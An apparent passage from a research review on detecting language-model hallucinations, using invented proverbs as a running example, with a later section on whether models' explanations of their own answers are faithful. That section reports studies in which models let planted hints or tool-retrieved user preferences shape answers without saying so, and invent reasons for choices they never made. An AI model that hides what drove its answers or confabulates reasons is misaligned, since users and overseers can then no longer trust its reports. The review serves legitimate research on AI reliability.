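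Farquhar and colleagues handled longer texts by splitting them into separate claims. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and extracted 150 claims. For each claim, they generated questions that the claim would answer, asked the model each question three more times, and compared the new answers with the original claim. This worked better than asking the model whether the claim was true. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler procedure. It sorts 25 new answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, then calculates the entropy of the three groups.

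Splitting answers about sayings into separate claims would be useful because a saying's supposed history may change between samples while its meaning stays much the same, as happened with "you can't get a song out of Mitzi". Measuring entropy could then reveal the invented history, but it would miss the false claim that the saying exists if every sample made it.

### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They counted such errors on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors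 therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

The definition of a self-consistent error is strict enough to exclude the made-up proverb in the example, because one answer in ten differed, even though the entropy is low enough for the error to go undetected. However, Tan and colleagues sampled with less randomness than Farquhar and colleagues, which makes repeated answers more likely.

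In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions. They measured how often wrong answers had an entropy of exactly zero, meaning that all the samples fell into one group. The share of wrong answers with zero entropy ranged from 39% on deliberately ambiguous questions to 99% on questions about invented financial texts. The highest figure may partly reflect the grouping method. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by overall similarity instead of entailment, so two sentences that differed only in a name or an amount could end up together. A measure that kept small differences between the answers raised the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on the financial questions from 0.49 to 0.75, so the samples evidently differed in ways that the grouping had missed.

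Agreement among a model's answers is an especially poor guide to correctness on hard multiple-choice questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 answers per question to graduate-level science questions with four options. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often and was wrong 36% of the time when it did, although the two models were about equally accurate overall.

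Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them in a smaller test, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions. Models can therefore converge on an answer because of an irrelevant feature of the question. Similarly, the words of a made-up proverb bear on what it might mean but are irrelevant to whether anyone uses it.

### How far detectors drop

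Tan and colleagues compared semantic entropy with three other kinds of detector. One uses the average probability of the tokens in the answer. Another asks the model whether its answer is true and measures the probability of a "true" reply. The third, a probe, is a small classifier trained to recognise errors from the model's internal activity. The table shows the published AUROC scores, averaged over four models and both sets of questions.

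| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, trained on the same set of questions | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, trained on the other set | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy goes from one of the best detectors to slightly worse than chance, partly because of how the test works. Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors because the samples agreed, so the entropy of these errors had to be close to zero. Some right answers vary a little, which gives them higher entropy than the errors and makes them score as more doubtful. The other detectors don't compare samples, so their declines are better evidence that repeated errors are hard to recognise.

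Semantic entropy has also scored poorly in recent tests that included all kinds of errors. Pawar and colleagues found AUROC scores between 0.48 and 0.62 for GPT-5.4. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy alone and 0.82 for the best run of a detector that combines it with 30 other measurements. These tests used different questions from the 2024 study, and Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers differently, so the lower scores don't prove that newer models are harder to check. But they show that the method's average of 0.79 on older models is a poor reason to trust it today.

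### Certain and wrong

A model may also repeat a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They then put each question in a slightly different setting, such as a message from a child who wanted help with a school project, and kept the cases in which the model answered wrongly.

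Researchers measured the models' certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had a certainty above that threshold. For the basic version of Mistral, about 20% of the wrong answers began with a token the model had given a probability of at least 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% began with a token at 0.9 or higher. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 made its errors with the same certainty as the 9-billion version, or slightly more.

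Many of the same errors recurred when Simhi and colleagues used another setting, so they weren't just noise. On trivia questions, the instruction-trained Mistral's high-certainty errors in the two settings overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for errors picked at random.

An invented saying has no correct meaning, so these results don't apply to it directly. But a model may be able to recognise that nobody uses the saying. In Jung and Gonen's test, Gemini 3.6 Flash rarely treated invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but often did when asked what they meant. Some of these mistakes may resemble the errors that Simhi and colleagues studied, in which a change of wording leads a model away from an answer it can give. Repeating only the question "What does this saying mean?" would not reveal that the model gives a better answer to "Does this saying exist?"

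### Reading the model's activity

The probes in Tan and colleagues' test did much better on repeated errors than the detectors that used only the model's answers or probabilities. The model's internal activity must therefore contain some information about these errors that repeated sampling doesn't reveal. But a probe needs examples already labelled right or wrong, and it works only on models whose internal activity is accessible. It also did worse when Tan and colleagues trained it on trivia and tested it on science, or the reverse. Both sets consist of short factual questions. Explanations of proverbs are less similar to either, so a probe trained on trivia might do even worse on them.

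Researchers don't yet agree on which part of the model's activity to use. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, found that a model's attention was more spread out when it produced false content, both in answers to factual questions and in news summaries. The amount of attention to earlier text distinguished true from false content only in the summaries. The average of the numbers each layer produced was nearly the same for true and false content. A probe can still work, because it can use a pattern across thousands of numbers even when their average doesn't change.

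Token probabilities contain less information than a model's full internal activity, but some companies make them available to users. Pawar and colleagues calculated a score from these probabilities for cases in which all the samples had fallen into one group. On six of the seven sets of questions, the score usually showed more uncertainty for wrong answers than for right ones. But depending on the set, 21% to 56% of the wrong answers looked more certain than a typical right answer.

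A probe might detect invented sayings from familiarity signals like those Ferrando and colleagues found for names. Researchers would need to train it on real and invented sayings made of equally common words. Otherwise it might learn to flag odd words such as "badger" and miss a plausible fake.

### Asking a second model

A second model may not share an error that the first makes consistently. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. They therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's activity, and combined its score with that of a probe trained on the first model's activity. The average AUROC on self-consistent errors rose from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same set of questions, and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the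 other set.

The second model may have helped mostly because it contained more knowledge. For science questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, the first model's probe scored 0.825. Adding a small Llama model raised this to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama instead raised it to 0.879. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same Qwen family helped nearly as much, raising the score to 0.869. The best combination with this large Qwen gave the smaller model's probe no weight.

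Two methods need no labelled examples. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared the similarity of answers across models with the similarity of each model's own answers. With five fairly small models, they found that disagreement between models was higher for wrong answers specifically when each model's own answers agreed. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second model to measure how improbable the words of the first model's answer are. On a broad test of academic knowledge, this measure identified errors better than the first model's own entropy for 12 of 15 pairs of models.

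Other studies found that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models from different companies gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. Accurate models tended to share more of their errors than inaccurate ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of the questions, while the best single model was right on about 90%. For 98% of the questions, at least one model was right.

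These figures conflict less with Tan and colleagues' 9.6% than they seem to. The 87% covers only models that had already failed a question, while the 9.6% also includes the questions that the larger Llama answered correctly. Multiple-choice questions also offer only a few wrong answers, and one of them may be especially attractive. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and two Claude models chose the same wrong option much more often than their general preferences would predict.

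Using models from different companies may not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judged the same statements. If the two models accept false statements at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept a given false statement is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

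Suppose two models each accept 30% of invented sayings as real. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept a given invented saying is 9%. That chance rises to 19.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 30% if the correlation is 1.

Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read 15 models' verdicts on whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. How often each model was wrong mattered at least as much as how similar their errors were. Reading the verdicts from internal activity instead of from the models' answers reduced shared acceptance from 13% to 9%, almost entirely because the verdicts were more accurate.

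They also trained a detector to find false statements among those that both models had accepted. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the kind of statement it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new kinds. A detector that used just one model's activity did equally well.

Contradictions reveal some shared errors without any labels. If two models both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both must be wrong about one of them. A program could similarly test "this is an established saying" and its denial to catch models that contradict themselves, as DeepSeek-V3 often did in *FFE-Hallu*. It would miss the error if both models confirmed a fake saying and rejected the denial.

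Whether a second model helps with sayings probably depends on what the first one got wrong. If the first model makes up a birthday, a second model that doesn't know the date will almost certainly guess a different one, and the disagreement shows that the dates are unreliable. If the question is about a rare but real idiom, the second model may have learned the meaning. But a made-up proverb has no conventional meaning for any model to have learned. Two models that try to explain it will read the same words, and both have probably learned many of the same related sayings, such as the one about being fooled twice, so they could easily invent the same explanation, as two people might.

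The second model's answer may still be more cautious. In the Tom's Guide test, for example, ChatGPT's answer treated the invented saying about ketchup and mustard as real, while Gemini's and Claude's answers expressed doubt. Gemini's answer also included an interpretation, so a program that compared only the meanings might have missed the most useful disagreement. A better program would compare whether each answer treats the saying as real.

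### An untested prediction

None of these studies measured semantic entropy on invented idioms, though others may have. On this evidence, the claim that an explanation of a made-up proverb would pass as reliable is a prediction. The results on repeated errors show that this could happen, but not how often.

To test this prediction, researchers could collect common idioms, rare idioms and invented sayings, and ask a model separately what each one means, where it comes from and whether people use it. They would calculate the entropy of the answers to each question and have people check how the answers were grouped. If the prediction is right, answers about meaning will have low entropy for many invented sayings, especially those whose words strongly suggest one reading. Answers about origins should vary more, because a saying's words rarely suggest a particular date or place. If the invented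 sayings produce clearly higher entropy than the real ones on all three questions, the words influence the model's answers less than assumed.

The researchers would also have to decide what to do with replies in which the model doesn't recognise the saying. Nine such replies and one invented explanation give an entropy of 0.33, the same as nine matching inventions and one different one. They would therefore need to record the content of the largest group of answers as well as its size.

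## Checking whether an explanation depends on evidence

When a model makes up the same explanation every time, comparing its answers won't reveal the fabrication, but researchers can test what the explanation depends on. If the model would have explained a false claim just as well, its explanation is no reason to believe the original claim.

### How much a convincing explanation is worth

As an illustration, suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has given the true meaning of a saying. Suppose also that the model explains true meanings convincingly 90% of the time and false ones 80% of the time. Given 100 true meanings and 100 false ones, it would explain 90 of the true ones and 80 of the false ones convincingly. A convincing explanation therefore raises the chance that the meaning is true from 50% to 90/170, or about 53%.

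A convincing explanation multiplies the odds that a claim is true by *t*/*f*, where *t* is how often the model explains true claims convincingly and *f* is how often it does so for false ones. The table keeps *t* at 90% and the starting chance that a claim is true at 50%.

| False claims explained convincingly (*f*) | Chance of truth after a convincing explanation | Chance of truth after an unconvincing one |
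|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 40% | 69% | 14% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% |

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky described the case in the first row in *Your Strength as a Rationalist*: "If you are equally good at explaining any outcome, you have zero knowledge." In the second row, an unconvincing explanation is more informative to the user than a convincing one, but a model like this rarely gives an unconvincing one.

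Asking a model to explain the same saying again adds little, because the words stay the same and its explanations are therefore far from independent. If they were independent, ten convincing explanations would raise the chance in the second row from 50% to 76%.

Experiments can measure how much harder false claims are to explain than true ones. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue both for and against answers to 100 everyday questions. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o argued for "a bedroom" because bedrooms are private and quiet, and against it because many people share one.

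People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 to 5. For questions about social situations, a favourable argument raised the average rating of wrong answers from 2.34 to 2.81. It lowered the rating of right answers from 4.10 to 3.84, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it seem doubtful. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03. People still rated right answers higher on average, but they could rely on their own common sense, which would help them much less with an obscure saying.

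In an older experiment, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 complete both "This is TRUE because" and "This is FALSE because" for the same headlines and trivia. They selected the best results and tested them on 1,192 people. About half saw verdicts with explanations, and the rest saw only the verdicts. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* reports that explanations of the wrong verdict changed people's beliefs more than explanations of the right one.

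However, one of the published examples seems to be mislabeled. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. If other items had similar mistakes, some of the "deceptive" explanations may have persuaded people because they were correct.

### Giving the model the opposite meaning

Keysar and Bly taught different people opposite meanings of "the goose hangs high", and researchers could do the same with a model. In one session they would tell it the true meaning of an idiom and ask why the words have that meaning. In a separate session, where the model can't see its earlier answer, they would give it the opposite meaning and ask the same question. Readers who don't know the idiom would then judge both explanations. With enough idioms, the results would give real values for *t* and *f*.

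This is a proposal, since no published study appears to have tested models' explanations of idioms this way. The nearest study, *Exposing the Cracks* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025), tested translation. It gave models sentences containing idioms, with a note on each idiom's meaning, and sometimes the note gave the opposite meaning. For example, the Finnish idiom "to Kankkula's well" means "down the drain", but the false note defined it as "to good use".

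Claude Sonnet 4 used the opposite meaning in 88% of its translations from Hindi, 65% from Japanese and 68% from French. Another model scored how well the translations conveyed the idioms, from 0 to 3. Without a note, Claude often translated the French idioms reasonably well, averaging 2.4, but its average fell to 1.2 with the false note. The true rate at which Claude adopted the opposite meanings may differ somewhat, because an automatic check found that only 65% to 70% of the "opposite" meanings for these three languages clearly contradicted the right ones.

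Sun and colleagues also print the reasoning of a model that translated "J'ai la chair de poule", which means "I have goosebumps". The false note gave its meaning as feeling indifferent. The model wrote that this conflicted with the actual meaning but that it had to follow the user's instruction, and it translated the sentence as "I feel indifferent". Sun and colleagues call this rationalising. It could equally be obedience, since a human translator might also use a meaning that a client insisted on.

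The opposite-meaning check has the same weakness. A model that explains a false meaning may still be able to identify it as false, so researchers should also ask it which meaning is right. If it objects to the false meaning unprompted, that is good evidence that it has learned the true one.

Opposite meanings may also be unusually easy to explain. A goose hanging high can suggest either plenty or food out of reach, but it is harder to see why it would mean "to arrive late", so researchers should include unrelated meanings too. The check also can't show whether a saying exists, because a model could explain two opposite meanings of a made-up proverb equally well.

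### Changing one word

AI Overviews claimed that "never throw a poodle at a pig" came from the Bible, possibly because of the verse about pearls and swine. A researcher could change "pig" to "goat" and ask about the origin in a new session. If the model still claimed a biblical origin, its claim probably didn't depend on the word "pig". If it gave a new origin involving goats, it would be composing a history to fit the words. A model that relied on a record of the exact saying should reply that it has no record of this version.

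The result is harder to interpret when the check alters a real idiom. A model that gives a history for "spill the lentils" may be recalling the history of "spill the beans", or it might treat "lentils" as a mistake and answer about the original without mentioning the change. Passing the check also doesn't show that the model's history of the real idiom is true. A model that has memorised the false story about ancient voting could correctly reject "spill the lentils" and still repeat that story for "spill the beans".

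Nobody seems to have used this check on models' histories of sayings, but *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) applies a similar one to puns. "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" is a pun because "dragon" sounds like "drag on". The study replaced "dragon" with "wyvern", "prolong", "brag gone" or "tick", all of which ruin the pun. It made such replacements in 200 puns and asked seven models whether each new sentence contained a pun.

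GPT-4o did best overall, but it rejected only 33% to 59% of the ruined puns, depending on the type of replacement. It did worst on replacements that sounded like the original word. All the models rejected at least about 80% of ordinary sentences, so they weren't calling everything a pun.

The models also had to name the two words that supposedly made the pun work. Native English speakers examined 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. In 66 of them, the rest of the sentence didn't support the claimed double meaning, and in 50 the two words weren't similar enough for wordplay. In one case, GPT-4o still reported a pun after the researchers replaced the crucial word, "attention", with "ukulele".

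These explanations didn't depend on the word that made the original pun work. Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that the models may have been repairing the puns, which would be reasonable for a misheard joke. Models released since then may do better.

### Checking existence, meaning and origin separately

An answer about a saying usually contains several claims that need different evidence. To confirm that the saying exists, a researcher needs examples of people using it, preferably from before anyone asked a model about it. Dictionaries and the contexts of those examples can confirm the meaning. To check the origin, linguists compare dated records with the date given in the origin story.

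Researchers should record the three results separately. For example, "spill the beans" is a real idiom, and a model that tells the voting story about it will probably also give the right meaning. If a grader marks the whole answer right or wrong, nobody can tell which part was false.

Finding no record of a saying doesn't prove that nobody uses it, as "had the radish" shows. *FFE-Hallu* argues that checking outside sources can't reliably identify invented idioms, because the task requires knowledge of the language and culture. That is a fair warning about checking whether a saying exists, but claims about its origin are often easier to check. If a model attributes a saying to the Bible or a film, anyone can search the text or script for it.

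Records are also better at refuting an origin than confirming one. The earliest known use shows only that the saying is at least that old, and somebody may find an older example. A story can have the right date and still be wrong, since many other things happened that year.

Asking a model to confirm its own claim does not check the claim against a record. Lawyers in New York submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) points out that the lawyers had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that one was "a real case" and that the others were in reputable legal databases. The lawyers could have discovered the problem by searching one of those databases.

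### Search results that repeat a false story

A chatbot that searches the web before it answers doesn't rely only on its training, but the pages it finds may be wrong. If it repeats a page's story that "snob" comes from *sine nobilitate*, the answer isn't a fabrication, because the page supports it, but it is still false. A program that only checks whether each claim matches a cited page would accept it.

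Models also sometimes treat joke pages as factual. In February 2025, according to *New sources of inaccuracy*, Google's AI Overviews presented as fact an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers.

If a chatbot invents an origin for a saying and somebody publishes it, another system may cite that page, and a second website may copy the result. A user who checks would then find two sources that agree, although both go back to the same invention. The *WIRED* article that AI Overviews cited on "a loose dog won't surf" made clear that the saying was made up, but other pages might not.

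A false page could also make a model's answers look more reliable. When Sun and colleagues gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B the opposite of an idiom's meaning, its translations got worse while its confidence in the words it chose increased. They measured confidence from the probabilities of individual words, not from semantic entropy. But if the model relies on the same false page each time it answers, its answers will probably agree, so semantic entropy will be low too.

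Training can make a model less likely to use false meanings, but it can also make it less likely to use correct ones. Sun and colleagues trained the same model on examples that paired an opposite meaning with a correct translation. For French, its use of opposite meanings fell from 68% to 11%, and its translation score with those meanings rose from 0.7 to 1.8. But it also used correct meanings less, and its score with them fell from 2.5 to 2.2. The model seems to have learned to rely less on the meanings it is given in general, rather than to recognise the false ones.

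Another proposal, which might work better, is to judge pages by the evidence they contain. A system could give more weight to pages that quote a dated use of a saying, which readers can check, than to pages that only retell the story. It could also count pages that copy one another as a single source.

### Models that explain their own answers

The calculation about convincing explanations applies to any subject, and people can check many kinds of claims against records. But users also ask models why they gave a particular answer. Such an explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer, and its faithfulness may have little to do with how sensible it sounds.

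Researchers usually test this by asking a model the same question with and without a planted cue that suggests an answer. If the model switches to that answer when the cue is present, they check whether its explanation mentions the cue.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), their cues included suggestions from a supposed expert and example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their step-by-step explanations.

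Later studies used reasoning models, which developers train to write out their reasoning before answering. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested six kinds of hints. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had influenced its answers, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public and 498 multiple-choice questions. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer, and another that the model itself had chosen that answer before. On average, hints changed the least susceptible model's answers 20% of the time and the most susceptible model's 45%. When a hint changed an answer, the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint between 40% and 90% of the time.

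These percentages depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and judge the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 75% of the hints in Young's test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's, and Young attributes the higher rate partly to more explicit hints. For the professor hint, one way of judging the reasoning gave an average of 54% and another gave 97%.

Some answers may also have changed by chance. The hint about the model's own earlier answer changed only 11% of answers, the fewest of any hint that added text to the question, and had the lowest acknowledgement rate, 36%. If a model sometimes changes its answer without a hint, chance changes would make up a larger share of this small group than for other hints, and the model would be right not to mention the hint in those cases. Repeating the questions without hints would show how often answers change by chance.

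Users who see only the final answer learn even less. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 88% of the models' reasoning but only 29% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. These differences are large, although a keyword can appear without any admission that the hint mattered.

Chatbots also pick up cues from emails, notes and other material they retrieve. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested 15 models with cues about a user's preferences, such as whether the user was liberal or conservative. One task concerned a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Some cues came from the user's message and others from a tool, as if the model had looked up the user's emails or browsing history.

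Answers matched the preference 43% to 58% of the time, depending on how the cue was delivered. All 15 models were less likely to write that they were tailoring the answer when the cue came from a tool, even though the cue's text was the same. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models were also less likely to write this when they had to infer the preference from raw material than when a summary stated it.

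Gema and colleagues call an answer that follows the preference without saying so an unverbalised adoption. Its rate is:

unverbalised adoption = share of answers that match × (1 − share of those that mention tailoring)

If half of a model's answers match the preference and 60% of those mention it, the other 40% don't, so the rate is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. But each preference had only two sides, so a model that picked a side at random would match it about half the time. Gema and colleagues used only cases where the model took no firm position without the cue, which reduced this problem but couldn't remove it entirely. If models ignored cues from tools more often than other cues, more of the matches with tool cues would be coincidences, which could explain part of the difference.

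### Why self-explanations need experiments

To find out what a model's answer depended on, researchers have to change something and see whether the answer changes. No dictionary or archive records why the model gave that answer. Researchers can save all of the model's internal activity, but the result is a long list of numbers rather than reasons.

The same problem arises with people. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position. They explained their choices by citing supposed differences between the stockings.

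*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models. A fluent account of a decision can be useful, for instance as a hypothesis, but it can be plausible without identifying what caused the decision.

Models sometimes explain a choice they never made, even though they can report a real one. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers asked models to choose secretly among ten numbered options. Nothing in the conversation recorded a choice, so the model was in the same state every time, and its later answers were spread across the ten options. Once it had named an option, its explanations supported that option. When the researchers instead put a secret choice and a reason for it into the conversation beforehand, the models reported that reason.

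Wu's experiments resemble the opposite-meaning check. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses, then sometimes presented the rejected response as their choice and asked them to justify it. The participants missed 91% of the swaps. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, this person praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate", although it called Lucifer a planet.

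Wu also told 15 models that they had preferred the response they had rejected and asked them to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The claim was easier to detect because the models' original choices and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had the models first choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, but six models still detected it nearly every time.

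Researchers can also change the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons to omit something from an answer. One was that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. The inserted reasons affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this.

Contradictory answers can reveal unfaithful reasoning even without planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for cases in which a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions and supports it with a different argument each time. A model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the model's tendency to answer "yes" may explain both answers better than either argument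 does.

Self-explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they help a second model predict what the first will answer when the question changes. The second model predicts once with the explanation and once without it, and the difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same kind of comparison to find out which types of explanation are most useful.

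This is consistent with the experiments on planted cues, because an explanation can improve predictions and still leave out something important. If a professor's opinion influenced the answer and every altered question includes that opinion, an explanation that never mentions it may still predict the answers well. Researchers would discover the omission only by removing the opinion from the question.

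Researchers could test a model's reasons for accepting a saying in a similar way. Suppose a model treats "never throw a poodle at a pig" as a proverb and explains that it has seen people use it. If that is the reason, it should not recognise a version with a goat. If it accepts that version just as readily, it probably had some other reason for accepting the original.
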